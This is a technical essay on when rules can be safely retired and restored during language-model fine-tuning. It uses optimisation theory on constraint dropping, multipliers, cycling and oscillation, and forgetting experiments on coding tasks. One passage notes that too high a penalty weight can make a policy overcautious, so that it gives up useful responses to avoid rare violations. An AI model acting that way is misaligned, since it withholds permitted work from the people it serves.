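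A simplified language model shows the same effect. Reinforcement learning often maximises reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this phase. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the best policy for given multipliers then has a closed form. If every violating response to a prompt earns Δ more than every compliant one, that form gives

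odds of a violation = odds in the reference model × exp((Δ − λ)/β)

Suppose the reference model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses, and the rule allows 2%. With Δ at zero, the best policy also breaks it 1% of the time, so the rule has slack and λ is zero. If a new reward then raises Δ to 0.5, with β at 0.2, the best policy without the rule breaks it about 11% of the time, while keeping the rule raises λ to about 0.36 and holds the rate at 2%.

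### When the problem is not convex

The proof depends on taking a small step from x* towards y. *Data-Driven Screening of Network Constraints for Unit Commitment* (Pineda, Morales and Jiménez-Cordero, 2019) gives an example where no such step exists. The problem is to maximise x + y, where x and y are now numbers and y must be whole. The constraints include x ≤ 4, y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 4.5. The optimum is (4, 3), so y ≤ 3.5 has a slack of 0.5. Yet removing that constraint moves the optimum to (4, 4), because y can jump from 3 to 4 without passing through the values between. The paper calls such a constraint quasi-active.

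Their main subject is unit commitment, the problem of choosing which power stations to switch on. In a small network with a demand of 85 megawatts, one generator is cheap and the other costs twice as much, and each must produce at least 20 megawatts if it runs. With all line limits in force, the best plan runs both, at 65 and 20 megawatts. No line is full, and the one closest to its limit carries 50.9 of a permitted 60 megawatts. But if the planner removes the limits because none is binding, the best plan switches on only the cheap generator. Once the limits return, that generator can deliver only 82.5 of the 85 megawatts needed. The limit on the fullest line had been forcing the second generator to run, even though that line had 15% of its capacity to spare.

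The effect can be small in a larger system. On a 73-node test network, Pineda and colleagues removed every line limit that was not binding at the optimum, 99.3% of the total. When they put the limits back, the resulting plans missed demand by 0.145%.

Neural networks usually have continuous parameters, so a smooth example is closer to training. Consider

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, with the rule x ≥ 0

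The graph of f has two valleys with a hump between them. With the rule in force, the optimum is near 0.96, where f is 0.29 and the rule has plenty of slack. Removing the rule moves the global optimum to near −1.04, where f is −0.31. The theorem fails because the straight line between the two points crosses the hump, where f rises above 1.

Removing the rule still leaves 0.96 as a local optimum, because every point close to it satisfies the rule anyway. Gradient descent that has settled there stays there, so a developer who deletes the rule and watches for a while will see no change.

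If later training adds a tilt cx to the objective, the slope becomes 4x³ − 4x + 0.3 + c. To the right of zero, 4x³ − 4x has a minimum of about −1.54 at x ≈ 0.58. Once c is greater than about 1.24, the slope is therefore positive everywhere to the right of zero, so the right-hand valley disappears and gradient descent moves left. With c = 1.3, it ends near −1.16 if the rule has been dropped, but stops at 0 with a multiplier of 1.6 if the rule is still in force.

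Slack is a much weaker warning sign here than in the convex example. Just before the valley disappears, x is still about 0.58, so the rule has 60% of its original slack left. A slightly larger tilt then moves x all the way past zero.

Reversing the change to the objective does not return x to its old position. If the developer removes the tilt, x stays in the left-hand valley and settles near −1.04. Restoring the rule as well brings x back only as far as 0. The slope there is +0.3, so descent keeps pushing x against the rule, and the top of the hump, at about 0.075, lies between x and its old position. The rule is now active under the same objective for which it was previously inactive, only because x started in a different place.

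Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, define the relevant constraints of a non-convex problem relative to the algorithm that solves it, since different algorithms can stop at different local solutions. They also cite an extreme case in which every constraint affects the solution. Finding the smallest set of constraints that gives the same result can require trying every subset, which for 20 rules would mean about a million training runs. Geng and colleagues give simple algorithms that avoid this search, but these apply only when the constraints that would each change the optimum if removed alone are together enough to determine it.

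### What a finding of inactivity covers

A finding that a rule is inactive therefore applies only to the reward and starting checkpoint used in the test. A developer who retires the rule should record both, and test again when either changes substantially.

Pineda and colleagues distinguish inactive constraints from redundant ones, whose removal leaves the set of permitted solutions unchanged. A redundant constraint is safe to remove under any objective, but fewer constraints are redundant than inactive. On the 73-node network, one method that looks only for redundant limits removed 64.3% of all limits, and another, designed to cover a wide range of demand, removed 53.3%. Whether a constraint is redundant also depends on the other constraints. In the paper's small example, y ≤ 4.5 is redundant while y ≤ 3.5 is in force, but with both gone, y has no upper limit. Similarly, a rule against deleting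 files without permission is redundant while another rule forbids deleting files at all. If the developer retires the narrower rule for that reason and later retires the broader one, no rule forbids deleting files without permission.

A different test allows for non-convexity. *Cost-driven Screening of Network Constraints for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2021) starts from an upper limit on the cost of the best plan. It then bounds the flow that any plan within that cost could send through a line, and discards the line's limit if the flow could never reach it. This test would keep the rule in the two-valley example, because the point x = −1.04 breaks the rule and costs less than the known solution, which costs 0.29. In the original convex example, a known solution at x = 2.5 costs 0.25, and every point that costs no more lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so the rule can be dropped.

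No developer can search every policy in this way. The closest equivalent is the earlier test, in which developers instruct the model to break the rule and check whether the violations score at least as well as compliant responses. This test can find a higher-scoring policy even when the policies between it and the current one score worse, whereas a trial branch that trains for a few steps might never reach it. Developers have to repeat the test when the reward changes because the results depend on the current reward.

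### Identifying active constraints before the optimum

Solvers also have to classify constraints as active or inactive before they reach an optimum. Burke (1990), in *On the Identification of Active Constraints II*, examines when the constraints that look active partway through a run are the ones active at the end. The theory covers non-convex problems whose objective and constraints have continuous first derivatives. It assumes that the solver's points converge to a stationary point, where no small permitted move improves the objective to first order. The solver uses straight-line approximations to the constraints at each step.

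The main theorem also assumes that every active constraint has a positive multiplier and that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Under these assumptions, the solver identifies exactly the right active set after finitely many steps if and only if the projected gradient goes to zero. The projected gradient is the part of the downhill direction that the constraints still allow the solver to follow.

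The convex example illustrates the theorem's guarantee. With w = 1 and the rule in force, the solver moves from 2 to 1.0, 0.4, 0.04 and then 0, where it stays. From the fourth step on, it correctly treats the rule as active. With w = 2/3, the optimum is also 0, but the multiplier is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Each step multiplies x by two thirds, so x approaches 0 without reaching it. The rule therefore looks slack at every step, although it has no slack at the limit.

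Overlapping rules violate the independence condition. Suppose the list contains both x ≥ 0 and 2x ≥ 0, which are the same rule in different units. With w = 1, removing either one leaves the optimum at 0, but removing both moves it to −0.5. A developer who tests removals one at a time would conclude that both rules are safe to retire. Language-model rule lists contain such overlaps. Dynalize, for example, has two penalties for excessive length. If removing a batch of rules in a trial branch leads to violations that don't appear when any one of them is removed alone, overlap is a likely reason.

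Burke argues that a theory based only on first derivatives essentially requires the independence condition, and regards this as a negative result because the condition is severe. The theorem also doesn't give the number of steps needed, so a developer at step 100 can't use it to tell whether the rules that look active are the final ones.

Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023) review a related theorem in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*. It gives conditions under which a local solution and its multipliers change smoothly when the problem changes slightly. The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, every constraint must have either slack or a positive multiplier, and the problem must curve upward in the directions that the active constraints leave open. Under these conditions, a slack rule stays slack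 if the change is small enough, but the theorem gives no general figure for how small the change must be.

Extrapolating from the starting rate of movement is unreliable. In the convex example, x initially falls by 5 for each unit of w, which predicts that the rule will become active at w = 0.4. It actually becomes active at w = 0.67, so the estimate is conservative. In the two-valley example, x initially falls by 0.14 for each unit of tilt, which predicts trouble at c ≈ 6.8. But the valley disappears at c = 1.24, because the curve flattens at the valley's lowest point and the third condition fails.

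### Which assumptions neural networks fail

The convex theorem does hold for an idealised language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) treats the policy itself as the variable, so x is a complete list of response probabilities. Its reward objective is concave, as the theorem requires for maximisation, and the expected harm from responses is linear in the policy. An equal mix of two policies therefore has a violation rate midway between theirs. This means the small step in the proof is always possible, and a rule with slack can be dropped as long as the reward stays the same.

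However, training changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the network's parameters, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* notes that the problem is then no longer concave. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally produce a network that behaves like a mixture of the two. A small step from one set of parameters towards a better one may therefore lower the reward or break another rule, so the proof no longer applies.

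*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) shows that solving the problem through multipliers comes very close to the true constrained optimum if the network can closely approximate any policy and the constraints meet certain conditions. This makes multipliers more meaningful for large networks than non-convexity alone would suggest. But the result assumes that training solves the optimisation problem for the policy, and gradient descent may stop at a local optimum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the guarantees for multiplier methods hold only on average over the policies produced during training, and that a large model's parameters cannot be averaged.

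Training also does not fully meet Burke's assumptions. Runs often stop after a set number of steps, whether or not they have reached a stationary point. The gradient comes from a limited sample of rollouts, so it is noisy and need not settle at zero. That noise could in principle carry a policy over a low hump. Smoothness is less of a problem, because the probability of a violation can change smoothly with the parameters even though a judge's verdict is either pass or fail.

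Some training methods do compute multipliers, which are penalty weights on the constraints. SAFETY-GRPO, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), alternates between updating the policy and updating the weight for each constraint. In the standard version of this approach, the weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but never below zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead fixes the weight and applies the penalty only when the expected cost passes a threshold. In both designs, as with the discounted weights in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, training keeps measuring a satisfied rule, so the penalty can return if the objective changes.

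## Retiring and restoring rules without cycling

An inactive rule can become active again as training continues, so a developer who checks retired rules between stages will sometimes have to restore one. Training with the restored rule changes the policy, and other rules can then look inactive, so the developer may retire those too. This process may settle on a list of rules that works, or it may cycle, repeatedly returning to an earlier list without producing a policy that satisfies every rule. Constraint generation carries the same risk, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a solver can drop constraints safely.

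### Why the loop stops in the good case

The loop always stops if there are finitely many rules, some solution satisfies them all, and the solver finds an exact optimum in each round. This guarantee also assumes that the rules are convex, the objective is strictly convex, and neither changes from round to round. Strictly convex means that the objective's graph between any two points lies strictly below the line segment joining them. Two solutions therefore can't tie for best, because the point halfway between them would be better than both.

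Let v(W) be the lowest objective value that a working set W allows, and let x_W be the solution that achieves it. The proof goes through a single round.

1. The solver drops the rules that have slack at x_W, which leaves a smaller set W′. By the convex theorem from the previous section, x_W is still optimal, so v(W′) = v(W). Strict convexity makes it the only optimum.
2. The check finds a rule that x_W breaks, and the solver adds it to W′. Every solution that the new working set permits was also permissible under W′, but x_W is no longer among them. All the others have a higher objective value than x_W, so the optimal value rises.
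3. The optimal value therefore rises in every round. A given working set has only one optimal value, so no working set can come back. A list of N rules has 2^N subsets, so the rounds must end, and they end only when the check finds no violation.

The final solution satisfies every rule and is optimal under a shorter list, so no solution that satisfies the full list can be better.

The solver may still add and drop individual rules before it finishes. Suppose the objective is x² + y² and the rules are A (x ≥ 1), B (x + y ≥ 3) and C (y ≥ 2.5). The solver starts with no rules and adds one violated rule per round.

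| Round | Rules in force | Solution (x, y) | Objective | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (0, 0) | 0 | None | A |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 1 | None | B |
| 3 | A, B | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | A | C |
| 4 | B, C | (0.5, 2.5) | 6.5 | None | A |
| 5 | A, B, C | (1, 2.5) | 7.25 | B | None |

Rule A has slack in round 3, so the solver drops it. Adding C then pushes x below 1, and A has to return. This isn't a cycle, because the objective has risen and the same list of rules never recurs. Likewise, the return of Dynalize's penalty for overlong stories doesn't show that the method was cycling. To detect a cycle, a developer has to record the full list of rules in force at each stage and the reward the policy earned from everything else. If an earlier list returns with the same reward, the loop is making no progress.

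### How a cycle starts

Step 2 of the proof fails if several solutions tie for best. Suppose the solver minimises y, where y lies between 0 and 1 and x lies between −2 and 2. Rule A is x ≤ 1 and rule B is x ≥ −1. The objective doesn't depend on x, so the solver always returns y = 0 but can return any x that the working set permits.

With no rules in force, the solver might return x = 2, which breaks A. With A in force, it might return x = −2, which gives A a slack of 3 but breaks B, so the solver drops A and adds B. With only B in force, it might return x = 2 again, which gives B slack but breaks A. The solver can swap A and B forever, even though x = 0 satisfies both. Each removal follows the convex theorem, and the objective is 0 in every round.

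Keeping both rules ends the cycle, because x must then stay between −1 and 1. Adding a small strictly convex term to the objective, such as 0.01(x − 2)², also ends it. With this term, the first solution is still x = 2, but once A applies, the optimum is x = 1, which also satisfies B.

Language models have ties of this kind whenever breaking a rule makes no difference to the rest of the reward. The usual penalty for diverging from a reference model helps to break them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* notes that this penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy's response probabilities. For a maximisation problem, that is a stronger condition than the proof needs. Continuing from the last checkpoint has a similar effect. If x starts at 2 and the developer restores A, gradient descent moves x to 1 and stops there,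 without going on to −2. A developer who restarts every round from the original model with a new random seed loses this protection, because each run may settle the tie differently.

A more likely cause of cycling is a rule that only looks inactive. For example, minimizing the earlier objective (x − 2)² + (x + 3)² under the rule x ≥ 0 gives x = 0, which satisfies the rule with no slack, and the rule's multiplier is 2. If the developer sees a perfect record and retires the rule, x moves to −0.5. At the next check, the developer finds the violation and restores the rule, x returns to 0, and the record is perfect again. This cycle occurs even though the objective is strictly convex, because the developer dropped an active rule.

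The two cycles differ in their objective value, which never changes in the tie. When the developer mistakenly retires the active rule, the value improves from 13 to 12.5, then returns to 13 when the rule is restored. Dropping an inactive rule from a convex problem can't improve the optimum. So if a trial branch without the rule scores higher on the rest of the reward than the branch that kept it, the rule was probably constraining the policy, and the developer should keep it even if neither branch has broken it yet. Small differences may be noise, and several branches with different seeds would give a better estimate.

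### What solvers require before dropping a constraint

Early cutting-plane methods kept every constraint they added, so the set of permitted solutions could only shrink. *Cutting-Plane Methods without Nested Constraint Sets* (Donald Topkis, 1970) gives conditions under which a solver may drop inactive constraints after each round. For maximisation problems, one condition is that the objective is uniformly concave, which is a stronger requirement than strict concavity. *A Note on Cutting-Plane Methods Without Nested Constraint Sets* (Topkis, 1970) gives a simpler proof of a result by Eaves and Zangwill that weakens this requirement.

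Uniform curvature matters when there are infinitely many constraints. The proof above shows that the objective rises every round, but without a finite list the rises could become smaller and smaller while the solutions kept jumping about. Suppose the objective curves upward at a rate of at least m in every direction. The solution x_k is optimal over a convex set that contains the next solution, x_(k+1), so the objective can't slope downward from x_k towards x_(k+1). The curvature then raises it by at least

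(m/2) · |x_(k+1) − x_k|²

The rises together can't exceed the gap G between the first and final objective values. The solution can make at most 2G/(m·d²) moves of length d or more. In the table above, m is 2 and G is 7.25, so the solution could make at most seven moves of length 1 or more, and it made three.

*On Constraint Dropping Schemes and Optimality Functions* (1979) later extended the theory to outer-approximation algorithms, which start from a loose description of the permitted region and tighten it, with applications in computer-aided design. Outer-approximation methods can also drop constraints in problems with several local optima, but they find the global optimum of each simplified problem, which is infeasible for a neural network.

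#### Dropping by multiplier

The exchange method that Wei and colleagues describe keeps only active constraints with a positive multiplier. It therefore drops slack constraints as well as those that have no slack but a multiplier of zero. In a convex problem, this doesn't change the optimal value. We know the solution is optimal because it minimizes the objective plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers, and a constraint with a weight of zero adds nothing to that sum.

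This rule also handles overlapping constraints. In the earlier example with x ≥ 0 and 2x ≥ 0, each constraint seemed safe to drop when tested alone. Their multipliers must satisfy λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 2, so at least one is positive, and the solver will never drop both at once. A developer who uses fixed penalty weights has no such multipliers and has to test removing several rules together.

#### Making removal depend on progress

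*A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (Mehrotra and Papp, 2018) avoids the need for strict convexity by tying each removal to the solver's progress. In every round, the algorithm finds the solution with the largest σ, where the solution must beat the best objective value so far by at least σ and clear each constraint in the working set by at least σ times a factor chosen for that constraint. If the solution breaks a constraint outside the working set, the algorithm adds that constraint. Otherwise, the solution becomes the new best.

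A constraint can leave only if it has slack beyond the required margin and σ has shrunk by at least a factor of β since the constraint entered. The user picks a β greater than 1 in advance. With β = 2, a constraint that entered when σ was 0.8 has to stay until σ is 0.4 or less.

The proof of convergence is by contradiction. The margin σ never rises, because the solver drops only inactive constraints and the best known value only improves. If σ levelled off above zero, it would eventually shrink too little for the solver to drop any new constraint. From then on, every new solution would lie at least some fixed distance from all the previous ones. That can't continue forever in a bounded region, so σ must fall to zero.

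On the example that cycled, the algorithm finishes in four rounds. Suppose it starts from an upper limit of 1 on y, and each constraint's factor is 1. The first solution might be x = 2, with σ = 1, so the algorithm adds A. The next might be x = −2, where A has slack but stays because σ is still 1, and the algorithm adds B. With a margin of 1 on both rules, the only possible solution is x = 0. In the fourth round no further improvement is possible, and the algorithm returns x = 0, midway between the two limits.

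The algorithm still requires convex constraints with bounded slopes, a bounded region, and a solution that satisfies every constraint with some margin. The check must also find a violated constraint whenever a solution breaks one by more than a set tolerance, though it need not find the worst. Mehrotra and Papp's numerical examples finished so quickly that dropping constraints was unnecessary, so they don't show how much time the drop rule saves.

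Developers have no σ to measure, but they can make each further retirement of a rule harder. A rule restored once could need a clean record twice as long as the original before they retire it again, and a rule restored twice could become permanent. If there are 100 rules and each can be retired at most twice, there can be at most 200 retirements, after which rules can only return. The list must then stop changing, which ends the cycling whatever shape the objective has, though the policy may still break rules that are in force.

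#### Checking every constraint before dropping or stopping

Many solvers in combinatorial optimisation, which looks for the best of a finite number of arrangements, add and remove constraints as they run. Belloni and Sagastizábal (2007), in *Dynamic Bundle Methods*, cite a 1981 example for the travelling salesman problem and say that most such methods had no convergence proof. Their own method, for problems with an enormous number of linear constraints, keeps multipliers only for a working set of constraints and treats the other multipliers as zero.

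After a step that does not clearly improve the solution, the method may add constraints but never removes any. After a clear improvement, it removes the constraints whose multipliers are zero. It does this unconditionally for a fixed number of clear improvements, which gets rid of constraints that are obviously irrelevant. After that, it removes constraints only if a check has found no violated constraint outside the working set.

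A counting argument explains this last restriction. Suppose the check found a new violation after every clear improvement from some point on. The method would remove nothing and add at least one constraint each time, eventually running out of constraints to add. So the check must repeatedly find no new violations, and the convergence proof relies on those occasions. Under further assumptions, including that the function of the multipliers consists of finitely many linear pieces, the method reaches an exact solution in finitely many steps. It stops only when the expected improvement is within tolerance and the check finds no violations outside the working set.

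A developer can retire rules freely early in training, but later should retire none while any retired rule is failing its checks. Restoring one rule while retiring three others at the same stage breaks this principle and makes it hard to tell which change caused the next violation.

Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, provide an example of the check before stopping. Training gives each example a multiplier between zero and a fixed cap, and many multipliers end up at one of these limits. To save time, solvers set aside the multipliers that seem to have settled there and work on the rest, a technique called shrinking. After solving this smaller problem, they test the optimality conditions on every example, including those they set aside, and resume if any test fails. A wrong guess about what to set aside therefore slows training but doesn't affect the final answer.

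A final check doesn't test the solutions produced along the way. *Provably Robust Semi-Infinite Program Under Collision Constraints via Subdivision* (2023) points out that most exchange methods add a constraint only after a solution has violated it. The paper deals with motion that must stay a minimum distance from obstacles at every instant. An exchange method has to correct the motion after it has come too close, and the authors know of none that guarantees success. The corresponding risk for language models is that a developer deploys an intermediate checkpoint, or gives it access to real tools, when it may be breaking a retired rule that the next check would have restored.

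#### Penalties that grow too large

*Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (Bigi and Tomassini, 2026) studies a method closer to the way developers train AI systems. The method adds a penalty to the objective, equal to a weight ρ times the worst violation in the working set. If the solution still breaks a rule in the working set, the method multiplies ρ by a fixed factor (2 in the tests). It also adds the constraint that the solution violates most, whether or not that constraint is already in the working set.

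Adding constraints can make the solution jump around from one round to the next. To reduce this, two versions of the method include a proximal term, which penalises the squared distance from the previous solution. Bigi and Tomassini show that these versions can drop inactive constraints without affecting the convergence proof. After each round, both versions keep the initial constraints, those that the new solution breaks or only just satisfies, the most violated constraint overall, and the constraint in the latest working set that is most violated or, if none is violated, closest to it. The objective and the constraints don't have to be convex, but if they aren't, the method is only guaranteed to find a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

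The guarantee depends on ρ staying bounded. If ρ grows without limit, the method may fail to converge or get stuck at a solution that breaks the constraints. Suppose the objective is (x − 2)² and the two rules are x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, which conflict. With ρ at 1, 2 and 4, the solution is x = 1.5, 1 and 0. The point x = 0 breaks both rules by 1, and doubling ρ again doesn't change the solution, because moving either way makes one violation worse. When the constraints aren't convex, a solver can get stuck like this even if a solution that satisfies every rule exists elsewhere.

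Bigi and Tomassini prove that ρ stays bounded if the region is closed and bounded and the solver can't get stuck in this way at any point that breaks a constraint or only just satisfies it. In a convex problem, it's enough that some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A penalty weight that keeps rising while violations stay the same therefore suggests that the rules conflict or that training is stuck. Raising the weight further won't help, so the developer has to revise the rules or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

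Their tests also show what dropping saves. They ran each version on 100 convex problems with 50 variables.

| Version | Mean time | Rounds | Full checks of the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, keeping constraints | 17.13 | 12.57 | 16.11 |
| Proximal, dropping constraints | 12.14 | 18.50 | 22.38 |
| Proximal with a linearised objective, keeping constraints | 15.69 | 8.43 | 13.02 |
| Proximal with a linearised objective, dropping constraints | 10.91 | 11.19 | 15.90 |

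Dropping inactive constraints cut the mean time by about 30% in both versions. The solver needed more rounds and more full checks, but each round took less time. The balance may be different for a language model, where a round is a stage of training and a full check means sampling and judging responses on every retired rule. If the extra stages and checks take longer than judging a few extra rules during training, retiring rules could make the whole process slower.

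### Adaptive penalties as gradual retirement

Some training methods adjust a rule's penalty weight at every step, so there is no single moment when the developer retires the rule. The standard update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v − ℓ))

Here v is the violation rate in the current batch, ℓ is the rate the developer allows, and η is a step size. Once λ falls to zero, the rule stops affecting the policy until the violation rate exceeds the limit again. The update therefore retires and restores the rule gradually, without anyone having to decide whether the rule is inactive.

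The drawback is that λ takes time to recover when violations return. Suppose η is 0.01, the limit is 2%, and a weight of 0.5 is enough to cancel the gain from a violation. If the policy complies completely, λ falls by 0.0002 a step and reaches zero from 0.5 in 2,500 steps. A change in the reward then pushes the violation rate up to 12%. The excess is 10 percentage points, so λ rises by 0.001 a step and takes 500 steps to return to 0.5. At 512 responses a step, the policy would produce about 30,000 violations in that time.

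The actual delay depends on how the violation rate changes. λ would reach 0.5 in about 51 steps if every response broke the rule, but it would take 5,000 steps if the rate settled at 3%. The Dynalize and ARISE runs lasted 200 and 150 steps, so a run of that length could end with the penalty still far too weak. A fixed penalty of 0.5 takes full effect as soon as the developer restores it.

A developer can shorten the delay by storing the last weight that held violations at the limit and returning to it as soon as they exceed the limit again. Setting a high enough minimum for λ avoids the delay altogether. In group-relative training, the minimum has little effect while the policy complies, because a penalty that no rollout triggers leaves the policy update unchanged, as in the earlier arithmetic with eight rollouts. Letting λ fall to zero doesn't save any judging, since updating λ requires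 a fresh estimate of v at every step. The main reason to let it fall is that too high a weight can make the policy overcautious, so that it gives up useful responses to avoid rare violations.

If the limit ℓ is zero, λ can never fall, so the rule never retires. The multiplier λ may even keep growing, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, and so can't reach a violation rate of exactly zero. Wei and colleagues prove a bound for convex problems that shows why. If some solution satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least α, and its objective is worse than the optimum by D, the optimal multipliers add up to at most D/α.

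Suppose a very cautious policy has almost no violations and scores 0.03 less than the best permitted policy. With a limit of 2%, its margin is about 0.02, so the multipliers can't total more than about 1.5. With a limit of 0.1%, the margin is about 0.001 and the bound is 30. With a limit of zero, no policy has any margin, so there is no bound. A small positive limit therefore makes the multiplier easier to control, but it also allows λ to decay, so it works best with a minimum weight.

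### Oscillation

Adaptive weights can also swing back and forth. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* explains this with a small example in which one player tries to raise a quantity and the other tries to lower it, each adjusting in response to the other's last position. In training, the policy reacts to the current weight while the weight reacts to the current violations. Let u be the violation rate relative to the limit and m the weight relative to its correct value, in arbitrary units. With a step size of 0.1, the simplest version of the example is

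u_(t+1) = u_t − 0.1·m_t

m_(t+1) = m_t + 0.1·u_t

If violations start one unit above the limit and the weight starts at its correct value, violations reach the limit at about step 16. By then the weight is 1.08 units too high, so violations keep falling. At about step 32 they are 1.17 units below the limit, and the weight is nearly correct again. The weight keeps falling, violations rise again, and at step 63 they are 1.37 units above the limit. The swings grow because each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01.

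A developer who checked the log around step 32 would see few violations and might conclude that the policy had mastered the rule. Retiring the rule then would remove the penalty just before violations were due to rise. If a training method adapts its penalty weights, violations should stay low for at least the length of one full cycle before the record counts as evidence for retiring the rule.

Guarantees that hold only on average over a training run don't rule out such swings, which matters because developers deploy the last policy. According to the paper, methods that alternate a few policy updates with a weight update have no guarantee for the last policy, even in the idealised case where training controls response probabilities directly.

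The example leaves out the penalty for diverging from a reference model, which tends to damp the swings. This penalty can be represented simply by subtracting a further 0.05·u_t from the violation rate at every step. After 100 steps, the distance from the solution then falls to about an eighth of its starting value, whereas without damping it grows to 1.64 times its starting value. The example shows that oscillation is possible, but not how common or severe it is in real training. That would depend on the step sizes, the strength of the divergence penalty and how quickly the policy responds.

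The paper's remedy is an optimistic update, which adjusts the policy and the weights based on a prediction of each other's next position. Each step first computes a provisional policy and provisional weights from the previous predictions, then uses them to make the actual updates. In the undamped example, 100 steps reduce the distance from the solution to about 60% of its starting value.

In the idealised case, the authors prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. For a neural network policy, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Its size depends on the errors in estimating rewards and on how closely the network can match the ideal policy. Training could therefore still miss a rule's 0.1% limit on violations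 if the neighbourhood includes policies that break the rule 1% of the time.

Another option is to train the policy nearly to its optimum before each change of weight, which comes closer to the exact solutions that the termination proof assumes. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, and a network still solves each stage only approximately. Updating the weights in smaller steps than the policy is a compromise that takes less computation, but it lengthens the delay before a penalty recovers.

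### Which conditions fine-tuning meets

The convergence results need different combinations of conditions, and fine-tuning fully meets few of them. The substitutes below make cycling less likely or easier to detect, but only one of them, a limit on the number of retirements, guarantees that the list stops changing.

| Condition | Does fine-tuning meet it? | Nearest practical substitute |
|---|---|---|
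| Finite list of rules | Yes for a fixed list; not if a model keeps writing new rules | Match each new rule against the retired ones, and close the list before the final rounds |
| Some solution satisfies every rule with room to spare | Unknown, and false if rules conflict or a limit is zero | Look for one checkpoint that passes every rule, and allow a small positive violation rate |
| Same objective in every round | Often not, because developers change tasks and rewards | Treat each substantial change as a new problem and check every retired rule again |
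| Exact optimum in every round | No | Train until the reward levels off before changing the list |
| Strictly convex objective | Only in terms of response probabilities, and only with a divergence penalty | Keep the divergence penalty and start from the last checkpoint |
| Dropped rules have a multiplier of zero | Usually unknown | Compare trial branches, and keep the rule if removing it raises the rest of the reward |
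| Removal depends on progress | Not by default | Require a longer clean record after each restoration, and limit the number of retirements |
| The check finds a violation whenever there is a serious one | No, because it relies on samples and a fallible judge | Test every retired rule with prompts that tempt the model, and measure the judge's errors |
| Penalty weights stay bounded | Depends on the rules and the training method | Set a cap, and look for conflicting rules when a weight reaches it |
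| Weights and policy settle down together | Not guaranteed with standard updates | Use optimistic updates or smaller weight steps, and judge compliance over a full swing |

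## What happens to a behaviour after its training signal stops

How often a developer has to restore retired rules depends on how long the model keeps a behaviour once training stops rewarding it. Theory gives no general answer for neural networks. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers remove a behaviour's training signal, continue training the model and test the behaviour again later. Some of these experiments have shown clear losses, and others almost none.

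The most detailed experiment used coding tasks instead of written rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained two language models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B), to fix software bugs. The training pool held 7,500 tasks from three public collections, each task with tests to determine whether a repair worked. At every step, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. If all eight attempts at a task succeeded, the system retired the task and never checked it again. By step 350, it had retired 44% of the pool for the 4B model and 41% for the 9B model.

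Like a criterion that every rollout satisfies, a task with eight successes adds nothing to the update, so retiring it looks harmless.

### Luck or forgetting

A model that fails a retired task may have mastered it and later lost the ability, or may never have mastered it, since eight successes in a row can be luck. To distinguish these explanations, Liu and colleagues tested the same tasks twice. At step 350 they drew 300 retired tasks from each collection and gave the model four new attempts at each. They then gave the same tasks to the model from step 500. Scores would already be low at step 350 if luck explained the retirements, but would start high and fall if the model had forgotten the tasks.

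| Model and collection | Mean reward, step 350 | Mean reward, step 500 | Solved 4 of 4, step 350 | Solved 4 of 4, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 87% | 69% |
| 4B, SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 87% | 70% |
| 4B, Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 92% | 75% |
| 9B, R2E-Gym | 0.973 | 0.968 | 91% | 92% |
| 9B, SWE-rebench V2 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 89% | 88% |
| 9B, Scale-SWE | 0.970 | 0.967 | 92% | 92% |

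The 4B model had mastered most of its retired tasks at step 350 and was clearly worse at them by step 500. Lucky scores at retirement can't explain the fall, because the team didn't choose the tasks by their scores at step 350. The test wasn't too easy either, since the same model scored only 0.43 and 0.30 on not-yet-retired tasks from two of the collections.

The five-point shortfall at step 350 is harder to interpret because some tasks had left training long before, so it could reflect both luck and early forgetting. If the model had solved every R2E-Gym task 95.2% of the time, it would have solved 82% of them four times out of four. The actual figure was 87%, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of tasks, some of which may have been retired because of lucky passes.

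The 9B model's losses were all within 1.4 standard errors of zero, though the data are also consistent with a fall of two or three points. Easier tasks don't explain its better retention. Between 78% and 83% of the tasks retired for the 4B model were also retired for the 9B model. On the 4B model's own R2E-Gym sample, the 9B model from step 500 scored 0.960, compared with the 4B model's 0.851.

### Malformed output

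Part of the 4B model's loss came from more attempts ending in an invalid tool call or a truncated response. Such attempts scored −1, while an honest failure scored 0. On the R2E-Gym tasks, they rose from 3 of 1,200 attempts at step 350 to 28 at step 500.

If no other attempts received the penalty, the model succeeded in about 1,145 attempts at step 350 and 1,049 at step 500, so its success rate fell from 95% to 87%. Most of the 96 lost successes became ordinary failures to fix the bug, and at most 25 became malformed output. Each change from success to malformed output reduced the total reward by two points instead of one, so these changes account for up to 40% of the fall in mean reward.

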